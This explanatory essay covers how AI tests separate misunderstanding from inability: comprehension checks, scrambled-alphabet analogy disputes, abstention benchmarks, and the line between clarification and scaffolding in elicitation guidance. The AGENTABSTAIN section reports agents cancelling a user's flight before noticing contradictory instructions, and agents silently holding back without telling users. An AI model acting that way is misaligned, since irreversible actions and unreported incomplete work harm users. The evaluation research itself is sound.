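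OpenAI's audits also contain findings that reflect badly on the company, including its own model's memory of the answers and a recommendation it had to withdraw. A team with a different interest reached a similar figure. Jeff Da, a lead author of the repaired version, had helped create SWE-Bench Pro and so had some reason to defend it. His team counted 190 items (26% of the benchmark) with unstated requirements, contradictions or insufficient tests, the categories closest to OpenAI's. OpenAI's agent review found 27.4%, although the two totals may not cover the same items.

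## Testing whether the task was understood

Testers can't learn from auditing a test how a system interpreted a clear instruction, so they need to measure that separately. Some add a comprehension check to an experiment, a short extra test of whether the system understood the task. Others build benchmarks that treat understanding instructions as a separate skill.

### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models had learned general methods or only the familiar versions of tasks. They changed a basic assumption in each of 11 tasks and called the changed versions "counterfactual". One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. In base 9, 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over, so 25 + 36 is 62, and a model that answers 61 has added in base 10.

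A model that gets a base-9 sum wrong may have ignored the words "base 9", or it may have understood them and been unable to do the sum. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check that asks which number comes after a given one, an easier question whose answer also depends on the base. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, but a model still working in base 10 would answer 19. The table shows GPT-4's results, in percent.

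| Base | Comprehension check | Addition | Addition, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 82.3 | 60.2 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 23.4 | 38.6 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 38.4 | 56.5 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 |

If GPT-4 also misunderstood the base in a tenth of the sums and got all of those wrong, its accuracy on the rest would still be only about 43% (38.6 ÷ 0.9). The kind of misunderstanding the check detects therefore explains little of the loss in accuracy. The result for an early version of Claude is harder to interpret, because it got less than 1% of the base-9 sums right but also passed only 47.5% of the checks.

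GPT-4's base-9 score rose from 38.6% to 67% with two worked examples and to 88.4% with 16. The examples may have taught GPT-4 the method or shown it what "base 9" means for carrying. In the second case, the check had missed a gap in GPT-4's understanding.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Comprehension checks became important in a dispute about analogies. In a typical puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver must change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of their analogy tests without training on them. They concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

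Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 had seen similar puzzles in its training data, so they gave it puzzles using a scrambled alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. In some puzzles, a letter is replaced by the one two places after it in that alphabet. If "x y l k" becomes "x y l b", then "t n j r" should become "t n j a". GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as on the original puzzles. GPT-3 still did well when it only had to remove a repeated letter or sort the letters it was given.

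The comprehension check was weak. It used analogies that involved the scrambled alphabet but didn't skip letters, and GPT-3 was considered able to handle the alphabet if it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy. GPT-3 fell below even this threshold on one type of puzzle. Because the check was also made up of analogies, though easier ones, a low score could have come from poor reasoning rather than a failure to understand the task.

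In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used a better check without analogies. They showed the model an alphabet and asked which letter came after or before a given one. With scrambled alphabets, GPT-4 correctly named the next letter 100% of the time and the previous one 97% of the time. GPT-3 correctly named the next letter 82% of the time. On the simplest analogies, averaged over ordinary, scrambled and invented alphabets, people scored 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%.

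Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's work. They argued that solving these puzzles requires converting letters into positions in the new alphabet, and that counting is therefore an auxiliary task demand, one that language models handle badly. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the positions, without being told to, and did about as well as people. Their list of its errors implies that it solved 40 of 60 puzzles with steps of one letter and 30 of 60 with steps of two.

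Nearly half of the model's errors (23 of 50) followed another valid rule. When "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", for instance, a solver can sort the letters into the order of the puzzle's rearranged alphabet or swap the second and fourth letters. The two rules give different answers to the next puzzle, and the scorer accepted only one.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that a solver doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter, only what "next" means in the given alphabet, and that the models had shown they understood this. They also objected that the code had turned the puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, in which 5 6 7 8 becomes 5 6 7 9.

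Another weakness of the comparison with code is that Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length. The improvement may therefore have come partly from the reasoning. Difficulty with counting explains failures on steps of two letters better than failures on steps of one, because GPT-4 could find the next letter without code. When GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter, it failed in nine of ten cases, and it used code to measure the gap only in the case it got right.

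Even so, Lewis and Mitchell's check does not cover everything a solver has to understand. They asked directly for the next letter, but in the analogy the solver has to notice that the change was a move to the next letter. A model could pass every check and still not notice this. Noticing it seems to be part of reasoning by analogy, so this failure would count against the model.

Some newer models solve the puzzles easily. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 1,200 problems each in the same scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the problems with one-letter steps and 97% of those with two-letter steps. GLM-5.3 solved 59% and 30%, and people had averaged 51.5% on the two-letter steps. Long and colleagues do not report whether the models could run code, so their results don't settle the argument about counting.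 The alphabet has also been public since 2023, so it may have been in some models' training data.

### Passed checks, failed checks and dropped answers

A system can pass a check that it understands a rule and still fail to apply it. In another of Wu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4 had to place objects on a map with north pointing down. It named the new directions correctly every time, but it placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of the scenes, compared with 98% on an ordinary map. In a drawing task, GPT-4 had to write code for an upside-down picture of an object with a line across the top. In some pictures, such as one of a house, it correctly moved the line to the bottom but left the object upright.

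Lewis and Mitchell's work includes a case in which the check and the task don't seem to be connected at all. The task was to fill the gap in a grid of digits, and they moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner. Asked where the gap was, GPT-4 was right nine times out of nine and GPT-3.5 six times out of nine. Yet both models' accuracy on the puzzles fell from 81% to 48%. If the trouble had been finding the gap, GPT-3.5 should have lost more. (Nine questions about one grid is a very small check, though.)

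A failed check can mislead too, because the system may have misunderstood the check. Wu and colleagues gave Claude sentences with the words in the order object, verb, subject, and asked it to identify the subject and the verb. For the check, Claude had to put simple sentences back into normal English order. It passed 99% of the checks with the plain prompt but only 8% when the prompt added "Let's think step by step". Its score on the task hardly changed (59% and 62%). A tester who had used only the longer prompt would have concluded that Claude did not understand the word order.

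Researchers also check people who answer surveys. In an instructional attention check, the researcher hides an instruction in a question, such as "To show that you are reading this, choose the third answer". Researchers often reject people who miss it. Lewis and Mitchell gave two attention checks to each of the 263 people who did the letter puzzles, and rejected four. Webb and colleagues had people pick out the vegetable from a list, and everyone passed. Someone who passes these checks is still reading but may have misunderstood the scrambled alphabet, so the checks are not the human equivalent of the models' comprehension check.

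Dropping everyone who fails a check can also bias the result. Dropping four people out of 263 makes little difference, since including them would have lowered the human average by only about one percentage point even if they had got every puzzle wrong. The bias can be much larger when a tester drops the items a model misread, since these are often the hard ones. In this invented example, the model solves 90% of the easy items it understands and 50% of the hard items it understands.

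| | Easy items | Hard items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the tester | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Understood by the model | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Solved by the model | 81 | 20 | 101 |

The raw score is 50.5%. Keeping only the items that the model understood raises it to 78% (101 ÷ 130), but the model would score 70% if it understood every item. The filtered score is too high because most of the remaining items are easy. The p-pass@1 measure used for altered puzzles has the same weakness, since it measures accuracy only among attempts in which the model registered a condition. A tester can reduce the bias by calculating the filtered accuracy separately for easy and hard items and averaging the two, which gives 70% here. This works only if the misread items within each group are no harder than the others.

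### Finding the real instruction

Comprehension benchmarks measure understanding itself, so misreadings are what the tester wants to count. *Find the Intention of Instruction* (Moon, Seo and colleagues, 2024) began from the observation that language models asked to paraphrase the sentence "Write a creative poem about a turtle" often wrote the poem instead.

The benchmark by Moon and colleagues has 631 items. Each contains a text and four instructions, and the model has to pick the instruction that would have produced the text. The three decoys can be random or similar in meaning to the right instruction. In the hardest version, all four instructions make the same basic request but differ in a detail, such as the number of words. Moon and colleagues record how often the model picks any of the four, which shows that it understood what to do, and how often it picks the right one. The table gives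 both figures in percent for two of the 11 models.

| Decoys | GPT-4o: picked any | GPT-4o: picked the right one | Mistral-7B: picked any | Mistral-7B: picked the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.8 | 95.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Similar in meaning | 96.3 | 92.3 | 56.9 | 47.9 |
| Different in a detail | 97.9 | 48.7 | 31.1 | 11.3 |

Instead of choosing among the four instructions, Mistral-7B often did something else, such as carrying one of them out. GPT-4o almost always understood that it had to choose, but it was right only half the time when the decoys differed in a detail. It may have understood the instructions and failed for another reason. Rejecting some of these decoys requires counting words or sentences in the text, which is an auxiliary demand of the benchmark itself. The scorer may also have been too strict. It required a 90% match between the reply and the wording of the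 instructions, so a model that chose correctly but added an explanation could be marked wrong.

A model may also understand an instruction but, out of habit, fail to follow it. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) examines instructions that go against conventions a model has learned in training. For example, a user might ask for an exact copy of a text, including its spelling mistakes, and a model that is used to correcting mistakes might correct them. The model could have understood the request and overridden it, but a benchmark that marks only the final text cannot distinguish this from misreading.

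### Noticing that something is missing

Understanding an instruction includes noticing when it can't be followed as written. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each task description in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. Five researchers checked these versions. Seven models then had to tell 300 clear descriptions from 300 flawed ones. The best score was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

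The models also had to write the programs. GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the original HumanEval problems, 45.1% of the incomplete ones, 34.8% of the ambiguous ones and 6.7% of the contradictory ones. These drops are poor evidence about programming skill, because the scorer still tested for the original task. One MBPP problem is to compute the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version leaves out "triangular", and a model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. Larbi and colleagues treat this as a mistake, but it is a sensible way to compute the volume of a prism of unspecified shape.

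*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by giving credit for stopping. It has 263 pairs of tasks for agents that use tools. One task in each pair is complete, and the other differs in a single respect that makes it wrong to go ahead. In an invented example, one task is "Book the 9:00 train to Leeds on Friday" and the other leaves out the day. For each pair, the agent earns a point only if it carries out the complete task and refuses or asks for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random can expect at most 25%.

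Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired score, 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 81% of the complete tasks and 59% of those on which they should have stopped. The benchmark covers eight kinds of problem, including failed tools and conflicting evidence. The models' average paired score was about 51% when information was missing and 39% when the request was ambiguous. Each kind has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a single model's score on ambiguous requests has a margin of error of about 18 points.

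Many of the agents that failed had been shown the problem. In tasks where it came to light only during the work, 74% of the agents that should have stopped and didn't had already received the relevant information from a tool. Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure when an agent does no harm but never tells the user that it is holding back, which happened in 18% of the runs on which an agent should have stopped. That seems reasonable for a product, since the user would not know that the job was unfinished, but an agent's silence is weak evidence that it misunderstood the task.

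### Guessing or asking

These benchmarks reward an agent for asking, but a capable agent should arguably resolve ambiguity by itself. People delegate work to save time, and an assistant who asks about every detail saves them little. Much of what an instruction leaves out is available elsewhere. A good assistant knows which of two colleagues called Sam usually gets the sales report. An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask, but it can still choose the most likely reading, state its assumption and keep the work easy to undo.

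The argument for asking is that only the user knows some of the information. If a user wants to travel on Friday but hasn't said so, even a skilled agent can't work out the day, and a benchmark that rewards a correct guess measures luck. Some wrong guesses are also impossible to undo. Liu and colleagues describe seven models that cancelled a user's flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

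Each side is right about different cases, and a simple rule separates them. If p is the chance that the agent's best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of interrupting the user, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the agent is 90% sure of its guess and an interruption costs the user the equivalent of $1. If a wrong guess means reformatting a table, at a cost of $5, the expected loss is 50 cents and the agent should guess. If it means losing a $400 ticket, the expected loss is $40 and the agent should ask. A more capable agent can make its guess more likely to be right by looking things up, so it should need to ask less often, but it also has to judge well how likely the guess is to be right and how much a wrong one would cost.

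L seems to have had little effect on the models that Liu and colleagues tested. They held back correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only required a report. An agent that weighed the consequences should have been more careful with the first kind.

A test that counts only finished work can't measure whether an agent knows when to ask for clarification. In Larbi and colleagues' study, models had to submit a program, so a model that replied to a contradictory description with a sensible question would have failed. A tester who wants to measure programming ability should complete the description first. To test whether an agent asks when it should, the tester has to leave information out of some tasks, provide somebody who can answer questions, and include complete tasks on which asking earns no credit.

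## Clarifying a task or helping to solve it

Testers can repair an unclear instruction by adding what it left out, but they may add too much. Suppose a bug-fixing task requires a certain file name but does not mention it. Adding the name lets a correct solution pass. But if the tester also mentions which function contains the bug, the system no longer has to search for it, and a higher score is weaker evidence that the system can find bugs.

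A clarification tells the test-taker what the task is without doing any of the tested work, so someone who already understood the task would learn nothing from it. Scaffolding does part of the tested work. (Engineers also call the code around a model a scaffold, whether or not that code does any tested work.) Some help is neither clarification nor scaffolding. For example, on a test of setting up equations, a calculator does not explain the task, and it does only the arithmetic, which is an auxiliary task demand.

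### From a clearer word to a tool

The table shows seven common kinds of help applied to the question "How many orders came in March?" from the table-reading test used earlier. They are ordered roughly by how much of the task they do, from least to most.

| Kind of help | What the tester adds | What the solver still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing an ambiguous word | "Came in" means that customers placed the order | Everything |
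| Stating the answer format | "Reply with a whole number in digits" | Everything |
| Giving a worked example | A smaller table with the same question and its answer | Everything, though the example may suggest a method |
| Naming a relevant fact | "The dates give the day before the month" | Find the March rows and count them |
| Suggesting a method | "Mark each row with a March order date, then count the marks" | Carry out the method |
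| Supplying an intermediate step | "The March orders are in rows 4 to 17" | Count from 4 to 17 |
| Adding a tool | A program that selects rows by date and counts them | Choose the right column and month |

Which information helps the solver more depends on what the test is meant to measure. The fact about days and months gives away the answer if the test is about reading dates in unfamiliar formats, while the counting program leaves all the tested work to the solver if the test is about choosing the right column. Even an answer format can be a hint, since asking for a multiple of π in a geometry problem suggests that the solution involves a circle.

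### Four questions about a change

Testers can ask four questions to decide whether a change was fair and why it worked.

1. Does the added text contain information that the construct requires the system to supply?
2. Could a solver without the skill now succeed?
3. Does the change help solvers with the suspected obstacle more than it helps others?
4. Does an equally long but irrelevant addition help as much?

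For a good clarification, the answers are no, no, yes and no. Each question has weaknesses, though, so testers need to ask all four.

A tester finds out whether the added text contains tested information by comparing it with a written definition of the construct. This requires no experiment, but two people who define the construct differently will disagree, and more data can't resolve their disagreement.

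Testers can check whether a clarification helps solve a task by seeing whether a solver without the required skill now succeeds. One way is to delete the table and leave only the added text. If the task is to count the March orders, anyone told that they are in rows 4 to 17 can answer 14 without seeing the table. Another way is to give the changed item to a weak model. But partial help can go undetected, because a solver who cannot count reliably will still fail after the tester has explained the method. An unskilled solver can also succeed by guessing. If a tester turns an open question into a yes-or-no question, that solver will be right about half the time, although the new format contains no clue to the answer.

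Asking who gains most applies the idea of differential boost from school testing. This works only if the tester knows beforehand who has the obstacle, for instance from a comprehension check. The reasoning is circular if the tester assumes that whoever gained must have misunderstood.

Adding irrelevant text of the same length as a clarification shows how much a score moves for incidental reasons, such as a misleading phrase now being further from the question. It cannot show that the clarification was fair, because a sentence that gives away the answer will also raise the score more than an irrelevant one.

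### What the woman recognised

In the stories described earlier, a woman finds a transparent container of ice cream with a false label. GPT-4 usually failed these stories, but usually passed once they added that she "recognizes what is inside". The added words describe the story and not the task, so they are not strictly a clarification. People can reasonably disagree about whether they remove an auxiliary demand or solve part of the problem being tested.

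Pi and colleagues support both interpretations. They take the result as evidence that altered stories add demands that can hide an ability. They also write that a reasoner with a robust theory of mind should be able to infer that someone who looks at an object recognizes it, and that this inference is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind.

Whether the sentence contains tested information therefore depends on what the tester wants to claim. If the claim is that GPT-4 can work out what a woman wants from what she knows, the sentence supplies a premise, which the model still has to combine with her delight at finding the container. But the sentence supplies the answer if the claim is that GPT-4 can work out what she knows from what she sees. GPT-4's success with the sentence supports the first claim, and its failure without the sentence counts against the second.

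GPT-3.5 scored only slightly above chance even with the sentence, which is some evidence that the sentence does not simply give the answer away. But a solver could get every one of these stories right by ignoring what the woman thinks and always naming the real contents, and mentioning what is inside may encourage this shortcut.

GPT-4 gained much more from the sentence than GPT-3.5 did. This is not a proper differential boost, because nobody had first established which model had trouble with the inference about recognition. The irrelevant addition, in which the woman recognised the label instead, gives the clearest result of the four, because GPT-4 gained little from it.

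A second character would make the experiment more decisive. The story could also mention that the woman's brother has heard only what is written on the label, and the tester could ask what he thinks is in the container. The right answer would be the food on the label. A model that had only learned to name the real contents when it saw the added sentence would get this wrong, while one that used the sentence to keep track of what each person knows should get both questions right.

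### A worked example that teaches

A worked example can explain the answer format, the task and the method at once. For the base-9 sums described earlier, an example might show how to carry at nine as well as the answer. If the test is meant to measure whether a model already knows how to add in base 9, showing the carrying step reveals what is being tested, and a solver who had never seen base 9 could succeed by copying it. But the same example is part of the task if the test is meant to measure whether a model can apply a rule it has just been given.

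Testers can separate these effects by varying the example. The scores here are invented.

| Example in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| A base-10 sum with its answer | 46% |
| A base-9 sum with its answer | 58% |
| A base-9 sum with its answer and all the steps | 80% |

The base-10 example shows the format but nothing about base 9, so about 6 points of the improvement come from the format. A correct base-9 answer adds 12 points, probably by making the task clearer, though a clever solver could work out the method from it. The written steps add another 22 points, which should not count on a test of whether the model already knew the method. The comparison is imperfect because a base-10 example could also mislead a model into using base 10.

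In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, two worked examples raised GPT-4's base-9 score by about 28 points. If GPT-4 misunderstood the base in the sums as often as in the comprehension check, correcting that could have added at most roughly 10 of those points. The rest must then have come from showing the model the method or the format, or from correcting a misunderstanding that the check did not detect.

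### One sentence for a robot

Misunderstanding also matters for robots that take written instructions. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) covers two policies, programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Both had learned 40 simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The researchers ran them on 90 other tasks, and one person sorted every instruction that had led to at least one failure. The table gives the percentage of these instructions in each category.

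| Type of failure | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | 47 | 50 |
| Picked the wrong object | 25 | 22 |
| Moved too far, too little or with the wrong force | 23 | 22 |
| Abandoned the task after the first step | 5 | 7 |

The misunderstandings concerned words like "middle" and "back". When asked for the middle bowl, a policy took the one in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row on the table. The "back bowl" meant the one nearest the robot, but which bowl is at the back depends on where the speaker stands, so some of these instructions may have been ambiguous.

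The 47% and 50% are also uncertain because of the sorting rule. When a policy took the wrong object, the annotator called it a misunderstanding if the instruction identified the object by its relative position, and a perception failure if the instruction named the object directly. The annotator did not separately check how the policy had interpreted the instruction, so a policy that understood "middle" but misjudged where the bowls were would also count as having misunderstood.

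The corrective sentence in the paper's title did not address these misunderstandings. A person watched a failed attempt and wrote something like "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". GPT-5 mini converted this into a push with a direction, a size and a time, which software added to the policy's own movements. The policy never received the sentence. Kwon and colleagues point out that such a push cannot express "the other bowl", so they wrote corrections only for failures in which the robot had the right target but moved badly.

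A one-sentence correction often helped a lot with those failures. After the researchers moved the base of a real robot arm, it succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts to pick up and place a familiar object in each of two conditions, and in all 30 with corrections. With a new object, corrections raised its successes from 2 in 30 to 24. It failed every attempt to fold a shirt or stack boxes, with or without a correction. In simulation, corrections turned 65 of 139 failures into successes on the tasks the policy had learned, and 33 of 328 on the others.

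If a test measures the robot's own motor control, such a correction is scaffolding, because the robot is being tested on knowing how far to move and when. The results also don't show that misunderstandings are hard to correct. A clearer instruction, such as "the bowl in the middle of the row on the table", would have clarified the task, but the study didn't test that kind of help.

The simulated figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers retried only the failures. Some of those attempts might have succeeded the second time without a correction, and a correction can also cause an attempt to fail that would have succeeded. When the researchers applied one correction to all 50 attempts at a task with a microwave, it turned 5 of the 9 failures into successes and 8 of the 41 successes into failures. Rewording only the questions a language model got wrong can inflate its score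 in the same way. Testers should use the new wording for every question and also count the right answers that become wrong.

### What testing guidance allows

Organisations that test AI for dangerous capabilities deliberately help the models, a practice they call elicitation. They do this to avoid underestimating what a model could do for a skilled user.

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own, published guidelines (2024) that sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. Evaluators should correct "spurious" failures even in the final test, either by repairing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success. These failures include an ambiguous instruction that the agent interpreted reasonably, a simple formatting error, and an agent's assumption that a task must contain a mistake because it looks too hard. "Real" failures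 include faulty reasoning about a technical concept and the lack of a hint that only one task needs. Evaluators may try to fix these on practice tasks but must leave them uncorrected in the final test. "Tradeoffs" fall between the two. Correcting one would help on that task but might hurt performance on others, as with an agent that checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

METR's main test for a spurious failure is whether the same fix would work for nearly all tasks. For example, every prompt can include today's date and an explanation of the agent's tools, but not a clue to one particular puzzle. METR also expects an attentive person with no expertise in the subject to be able to spot and correct a spurious failure of behaviour. This is close to asking whether the help contains information the task is meant to test, because someone without that expertise is unlikely to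 supply it.

However, a fix that works across all tasks can still do part of the work being tested. METR classes a failure as spurious when an agent submits an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. A general reminder to check would fix this. Adding the reminder seems right for estimating what the agent could do with a little more training, but it gives the agent help with the skill being tested if the aim is to measure how carefully it works without reminders.

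METR calls these recommendations informed guesses that it has not confirmed by experiment. It warns elsewhere that evaluators will overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious. The guidelines are stricter about successes that look undeserved. Under them, evaluators should change and rerun those tasks only if there is a clear bug or the task has become much easier for people. Without this limit, a company could make a dangerous model look safe by dismissing its successes.

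The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allows more help in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which covers prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of a model criticise each other. Several of these techniques go well beyond clarifying the task. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have.

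NAAIMES, the international network of government evaluators, gives rules for keeping this help fair in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. As a starting point, they can use 70% to 80% of the items to adjust their prompts and keep the rest for the final score. They may use different prompts for different models if they want each model's best performance, but they should mark all the answers in the same way.

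Companies have not always reported this help in enough detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard called STREAM, and listed elicitation conditions among the weaker areas of reporting across the industry. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether a model got a clearer question or part of the solution.

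### Whether people get the same help

Help also affects comparisons between models and people. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving people the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the AI systems. That would prevent the mismatch in the study of nested sentences, where only the people were trained.

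Readers can rarely check whether testers did this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, meaning a result for people on the same test. Of those, one stated a time limit and one stated the screen resolution.

METR's own comparison of people and agents matched some of their working conditions but not others. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured as the time skilled people take to do them. On the largest set of tasks, people worked in the same software environment as the agents. The researchers also had someone complete every task at least once, which showed that the instructions were sufficient. On a set of eight-hour research tasks, though, people could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. On some of the shortest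 tasks, people could keep filling in a blank until they got it right.

People's failures can be as hard to interpret as a model's. METR (2026) explains that it left failed human attempts out of its time estimates because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If METR had treated a failed three-hour attempt as a sign that the task takes longer than three hours, its estimates of task length would have been higher.

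Identical instructions may also be less clear to an agent than to a person. METR's guidelines count it as a fault in the task if people relied on background information that the agent had no access to. Adding that information to the agent's prompt makes the test fairer, even though the agent and the people then get different instructions.

### How the purpose moves the line

The right amount of help depends on what the tester wants to find out. A company that wants to know how a model will serve ordinary customers should give it only the instructions that customers would write, including any ambiguities. A researcher who wants to know whether the model has a certain skill should remove the ambiguities but give no further help. A government that worries about misuse needs to know what a determined expert could get the model to do, so its testers should add the tools and advice that such a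 person would have. AISI, for example, relates its elicitation to the skills, knowledge and computing resources of different malicious actors.

Even the most generous test must limit how much help the model gets, because if the helper does the hard part, the result reflects the helper's ability rather than the model's. In a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the tester might supply a missing laboratory step. This is fair if the people the tester is worried about would know the step, but causes a false alarm if they would not. The question about tested information still applies, but the test now measures what the model and its user can do together, so the added text may contain anything the user would know.

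Evaluators need to treat tools the same way. Burnell and colleagues note that a test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching once the system can use the internet. They still prefer to test a system with its built-in tools, since that is how people will use it, and they accept that the same model will seem more intelligent with better software around it. The dispute over programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi was also about whether to test a model or a system with tools.

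A developer could exploit this flexibility by choosing the test's purpose after seeing the scores, calling a hint "elicitation" when it wants a high score and "scaffolding" when it wants a low one. To guard against this, testers can write down the purpose, the construct and the permitted help before the test. NAAIMES recommends this practice, called preregistration. Testers can also publish the scores with and without help. With a familiar object, the robot arm succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts without help and in all 30 with a written correction. The first figure is relevant to a factory that would leave the arm unattended, and the second to a factory with an operator who can spend about a minute writing a correction.
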